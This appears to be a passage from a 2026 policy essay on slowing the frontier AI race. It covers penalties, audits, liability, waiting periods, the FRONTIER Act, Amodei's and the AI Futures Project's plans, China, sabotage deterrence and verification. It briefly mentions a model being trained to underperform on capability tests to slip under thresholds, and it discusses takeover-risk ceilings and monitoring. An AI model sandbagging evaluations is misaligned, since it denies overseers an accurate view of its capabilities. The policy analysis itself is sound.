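If regulators impose a penalty of 4 only half the time, it costs the developer 2 on average, so the developer still races. The penalty must exceed 3 divided by the chance of detection to deter the developer. That threshold is 6 if the chance is one in two and 30 if it is one in ten. The whole prize in this example is worth 10, so no developer could pay 30 out of its winnings, and larger fines can't make up for very poor detection.

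Violations are easier to detect when there are inspectors and when employees are free to report what they see. The AI Futures Project suggests that if penalties were harsh, interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to check how a company uses its computing power. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act leaves out whistleblower protections that an earlier draft contained.

The FRONTIER Act would set fines of up to $10 million per violation and count each day as a separate violation. A violation lasting a year would cost up to $3.65 billion, or about 4.5% of what Anthropic raised in its stock-market listing. A developer might willingly pay that if it expected a year of racing to win it a decisive lead. Willful violations would also be crimes, which could deter executives more, since they would serve any prison sentence themselves, while shareholders would bear the fines. But punishment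 may come too late if the developer has already built a dangerous model.

### What each instrument changes

Disclosure rules help most when developers misjudge the risk or mistrust one another. They don't directly change what a developer gains from racing. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that if companies published data on how far they had automated their research, outside experts could project where that automation was heading. It adds that such openness was normal until recently. For example, OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training in detail in 2020.

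Audits do more if officials can block a model that fails, because blocking it removes the reward for building it carelessly, however rich the developer is. But officials have to be able to recognize a dangerous model. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone can yet do this reliably, Common Dreams (2026) reports, and they fear that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval." When tests are this uncertain, the burden of proof matters a great deal, because a doubtful model will go ahead if the government must prove it dangerous but wait if the developer must prove it safe.

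Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause, but only up to what they own. Anthropic was worth around $1.3 trillion after its listing, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Suppose such a company runs a 1% risk of an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $100 billion, but the company's is at most $13 billion, so it can ignore 87% of the expected loss. If the accident killed everyone, no court would be left to award damages. Compulsory insurance would help with large accidents that people survive, because the company would pay premiums in advance. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan mentions a proposal by Trout, Kvist and Dattani for a mutual insurer, owned by the developers, that would enforce safety standards.

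A tax on risk would also charge the developer in advance. In the example, the developer would owe $100 billion, and it would pay for any safety work that cost less than the tax it saved. But the tax would be hard to set. A regulator that estimated the risk at 0.1% instead of 1% would charge only $10 billion. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a fixed limit can work better than a tax when regulators are unsure what compliance will cost and harm rises steeply.

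The AI Futures Project proposes such a limit. Independent assessors would estimate the risk of an irreversible AI takeover at each company, and the government would set a ceiling, perhaps 1% a month. The ceiling would limit how quickly the risk accumulates but not the total. If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk, their combined risk would reach about 40% after 17 months and 60% after 30. The AI Futures Project itself calls a 1% monthly risk enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

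Requiring developers to wait before using a new model to help build its successor limits how fast self-improvement can go. Suppose a developer needs six months to build its next model, and each new model halves the time needed for the one after it. The first four models arrive after 6, 9, 10.5 and 11.25 months, and soon they come too fast for anyone to study. If the developer has to wait three months before using each model, and does no other work in the meantime, the models arrive after 6, 12, 16.5 and 20.25 months. However fast the research becomes, the developer can't finish more than about four models a year.

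In practice, researchers would keep working with older models during the wait, so the delay would be shorter. A developer might also make many improvements, each too small to trigger the wait. But if self-improvement turns out to be slow, the rule imposes little burden, so people who doubt the danger have less reason to oppose it.

Capability thresholds tied to safety let developers advance past a set level only if they have the required safeguards. A developer that neglects safeguards has to stop while a more careful rival continues, so competition rewards safety work. The Institute for Progress proposes a version that would give companies incentives to move resources to other work, such as developing new applications, once the automation of AI research passes a dangerous level. Any threshold needs a test that developers can't easily cheat. A company might train a model to underperform on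 the test, though the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by training the model further on the tested skill.

Caps on computing power are easier to check than judgments about safety, but they become outdated. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every year, then after three years a fixed cap permits the equivalent of eight times as much. A ban on superintelligence, if it worked, would leave developers with no reason to race. But it would also prevent whatever benefits superintelligence might have brought, and legislators would have to define what they were banning.

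### The proposals of 2026

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the year's main proposals. It would require any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish transparency reports and to notify the government of serious incidents within 72 hours, including any loss of control over a model, even if it harmed nobody. Larger developers would also need an annual independent audit, and licensed outside organizations would continuously assess roughly the five largest.

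The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use, but only after finding an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The bill would therefore let officials stop a dangerous model but not hold the whole industry to a slower pace. It would also override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, including those in the three state laws that Anthropic supported.

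Amodei's five principles go further. He wants risk assessments before training or internal use, tests by the government or organizations it licenses, embedded evaluators, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and thresholds that stop a model whose safety has not kept up with its capability. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, believes Amodei is the first head of a frontier developer to propose a legal limit on the speed of self-improvement. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile account, Amodei prefers blocking models to capping computing power, and he would let an agency block a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if it posed no imminent danger. That is a much broader power than the one in the FRONTIER Act.

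Critics think the waiting period is too short. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today," Common Dreams reports. The agency could extend the wait and set the thresholds, so the plan could come close to a pause if officials were strict but would mostly produce paperwork if they were lenient. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI suggests that someone write the strong federal bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill.

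Altman and Brockman propose limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it could still monitor its models. OpenAI would measure models partly by perplexity, or how well they predict text. A perplexity of 10 means a model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options, so lower is better. Perplexity is hard to fake on text a model has never seen, but it doesn't show what the model can do after further training or with tools. OpenAI gives no figure for any limit. Even if a limit were enforced, companies would still race to reach it first.

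The AI Futures Project's plan for US developers has four options. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. After that, it could require them to devote at least 70% to customers and 25% to published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Publication would discourage companies from disguising other research as safety work, because competitors could use the results. Alternatively, the government could bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after its training ended. The ceiling on risk would come last, once there were capable assessors.

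Sanders and Casar's bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would impose a permanent ban and pause advanced development until Congress passed comprehensive rules.

| Proposal | Strongest limit | Who would enforce it | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Suspension of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Makes it safer |
| Amodei's five principles | Waiting period, and a block on models whose safeguards lag behind | A qualified agency | Makes it safer and slower |
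| Altman and Brockman's limits | Ceiling on superintelligence relative to people | Not stated | Would cap it if somebody enforced the ceiling |
| AI Futures Project's plan | Temporary pause, then limits on research or risk | Government, with outside auditors | Stops it temporarily, then slows it |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Federal government | Ends it within the United States |

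Any of these could also arrive too late. The AI Futures Project believes the government could require pacing today with little preparation. A commenter on its plan replies that no statute provides for this and that the Supreme Court has recently been unwilling to read emergency powers broadly. The commenter cites the Court's ruling that one emergency-powers law did not authorize peacetime tariffs, and expects a new law, a new agency and its detailed rules to take four to six years. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates coding.

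Congress can move faster after a disaster. It passed a major accounting law about eight months after Enron collapsed, and the Patriot Act less than seven weeks after the September 11 attacks. But legislators in a hurry may choose whatever text is ready, which is a reason to draft a good bill now.

### Whether slowing down hands the lead to China

The objection from China applies most plainly to Amodei's plan, which would bind US companies and leave Chinese ones free. Hot Air argues that Chinese companies would never admit Western auditors. Chinese companies released the weights of a new flagship model nearly every month in 2026, and in November Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. In September, 33 researchers from ByteDance and several Chinese institutions published a road map to AI that improves the methods used to build its successors. US law can't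 recall a model that people around the world have already downloaded. If superintelligence brings military dominance, a US slowdown might only mean that China gets it instead of the US.

How serious this is depends partly on the size of the lead. If each 90-day wait delayed US developers by the full 90 days and Chinese developers kept their pace, two generations of models would use up a six-month lead and four would use up a one-year lead. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because it would have fewer American advances to build on. On this view, the United States could slow down for a while and speed up again if China came close. A year would be too long an estimate if Chinese developers are better at making their own discoveries than it assumes.

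A fast US developer may not keep its lead. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that frontier research in the United States is vulnerable to Chinese espionage and sabotage. If spies can copy a model soon after a company trains it, racing gives both countries the same model and leaves neither with time to make it safe. If companies used a slowdown to secure their systems, it could therefore eventually increase the US lead.

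Export controls on chips would also gain time, though chips already in China would keep working. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* lists a rival strategy of removing the controls to keep China dependent on American chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that democracies coordinate industrial policy where they depend on countries outside the group for supplies, and adopt common standards for reporting incidents. If several countries applied the same limits, developers would have fewer places to move to.

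A different kind of reply is that countries share the danger of losing control. A country that builds a superintelligence it can't control has not won anything, and China's own AI safety framework warns of a self-accelerating trend toward recursive self-improvement. But Chinese researchers are still working toward such systems, as are American developers, who have given warnings of their own.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that slowing down cuts the chance of losing control from 30% to 10% but raises the chance that China builds superintelligence first from 10% to 25%. The first risk falls by 20 percentage points and the second rises by 15, so racing is better only if a Chinese victory would be more than a third worse than humanity losing control. If slowing down cut the risk of losing control only to 25%, racing would be better as long as a Chinese victory was more than a third as bad.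 The objection about China is therefore strongest against a law that gives up much of the lead and makes AI only slightly safer.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, doubt that a state could race to dominance without interference. They argue that a state that saw a rival nearing superintelligence would have reason to sabotage the project, because it would be in danger whether the rival controlled the system or lost control of it. The threatened state could use a cyberattack to corrupt a training run or, in the extreme case, bomb a data center. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

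If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about deterrence, the United States could slow down without relying on China's goodwill, because it could threaten to disrupt a Chinese attempt to pull far ahead. Racing would also be less attractive, since a large lead would invite an attack. But they present deterrence as an alternative to a voluntary pause, and say a pause cannot change states' pursuit of military dominance. They combine deterrence with efforts to keep AI chips and models from terrorists, and with investment in US chipmaking and military AI.

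Deterrence requires each side to know how close the other is to superintelligence, because an attack that came too early could start a war over an ordinary data center and one that came too late would fail. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states announce in advance how they would escalate, make data centers more transparent and build them far from cities. They also say that surveilling rival projects and defining thresholds for escalation are problems with no neat technical solution. An agreement would be much better than sabotage, and fear of sabotage gives both governments a reason to want one.

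### Talks and verification

After a summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, the Trump administration announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. Amodei welcomed the channel but also wants strict export controls, a combination that may be hard to negotiate. Hot Air reports that China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook", and that a Foreign Ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

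A channel for incidents doesn't limit anyone's AI, but arms control has started this way before. In June 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline, and less than two months later they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests, which could be mistaken for earthquakes, because the United States had asked for seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union had offered no more than three. It covered only the tests that each side could detect from outside.

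The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, followed the same approach. In 1972 the two countries froze the number of missile launchers each had, which satellites could count, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. The agreement didn't limit how many warheads each missile carried, and both sides kept adding more. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan points out that the United States didn't create its On-Site Inspection Agency until 1988, after decades of negotiation over weapons whose effects everyone understood.

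Large data centers use enormous amounts of power and, like missile silos, are hard to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that computing power suits regulation because officials can detect it, measure it and withhold it, and because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. It also warns that such rules would miss dangerous uses that need little computing power, and could threaten privacy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how control over computing power could support international bodies modeled on those for nuclear technology.

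Better algorithms are like the extra warheads, because they make each data center more powerful without changing how it looks. Satellites also can't tell whether a data center is training a new model or serving customers. The AI Futures Project hopes to solve this with network taps that monitor traffic between chips, or by modifying hardware so that it can run existing models but not train new ones. It also worries about "dark compute", chips that inspectors don't know about. The project thinks governments might have to shut down most of their AI chips temporarily to reassure each other if they reached an agreement before such tools were ready.

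Some limits need more inspection than others. To verify a waiting period, inspectors would have to see what a company's models were doing every day, which China and the United States would both be reluctant to allow. A ceiling on the number of chips used for training would be less precise but easier to check. Domestic law can use a waiting period because a government can compel companies to give inspectors access, as it does for bank examiners. A developer that wants a verifiable international agreement could help now by testing inspection methods in its own data centers.

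### When the government is the danger

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Officials could be incompetent, use the switch against companies they dislike, or try to win the race themselves.

The government would probably regulate AI incompetently at first, because even experts don't know how to set the right pace. Mowshowitz reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that Boaz Barak wants people to keep control of AI, which would require capping the rate of progress, but knows of no good way to set a cap. The FRONTIER Act would give the new AI office no money and no power to demand documents. An AI oversight body could also be abolished. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks,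 existed under an executive order, and the administration dissolved it in January 2025 in the middle of an investigation. Congress could make a similar body for AI harder to abolish by creating it by statute and funding it.

Abuse of power is a stronger objection to some rules than to others. Under a ceiling on risk, an official could punish a company by exaggerating its danger, and nobody could easily prove the estimate dishonest. A rule that every company must spend 70% of its computing power on customers leaves less room for favoritism. The AI Futures Project thinks a risk ceiling is the best system if officials run it well, but acknowledges that it is the easiest to misuse.

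Leaving the law as it is doesn't prevent abuse either. The Trump administration needed no AI safety statute to act against Anthropic in 2026. The FRONTIER Act would limit officials as well as developers. Any federal official, including the president, would have to follow its procedure to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. The government would have to prove its case at a quick hearing and lift the restriction once the danger had passed.

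The worst outcome might be a government that stops companies from racing and then races to build superintelligence itself. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that such a project could bring forward the growth in computing power for AI by two years. The project might have better security than private companies, but it would alarm China and could put superintelligence under the control of a few officials. A law that restrained companies and exempted the military would make such a project easier.

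### What developers should ask for instead

The risk of bad government weakens the case for asking for intervention but does not necessarily defeat it. Suppose a law would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if officials ran it well and increase it by 5 if they ran it badly. Asking for the law lowers the expected risk if the chance that officials would run it well is above one in three. A developer that thinks the chance is lower should not ask for this law, but it could still ask for a simpler one that would do less damage if run badly, such as compulsory incident reports or a legal right of access for independent inspectors.

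A developer that fears officials will abuse their power should also ask for limits on them, including court review and the same safety rules for the government's own AI projects. If it fears China, it can ask for limits that adjust to what China does. The AI Futures Project suggests initially capping risk at the level the United States could achieve alone, then lowering the cap if China adopts similar rules and raising it if China speeds up.
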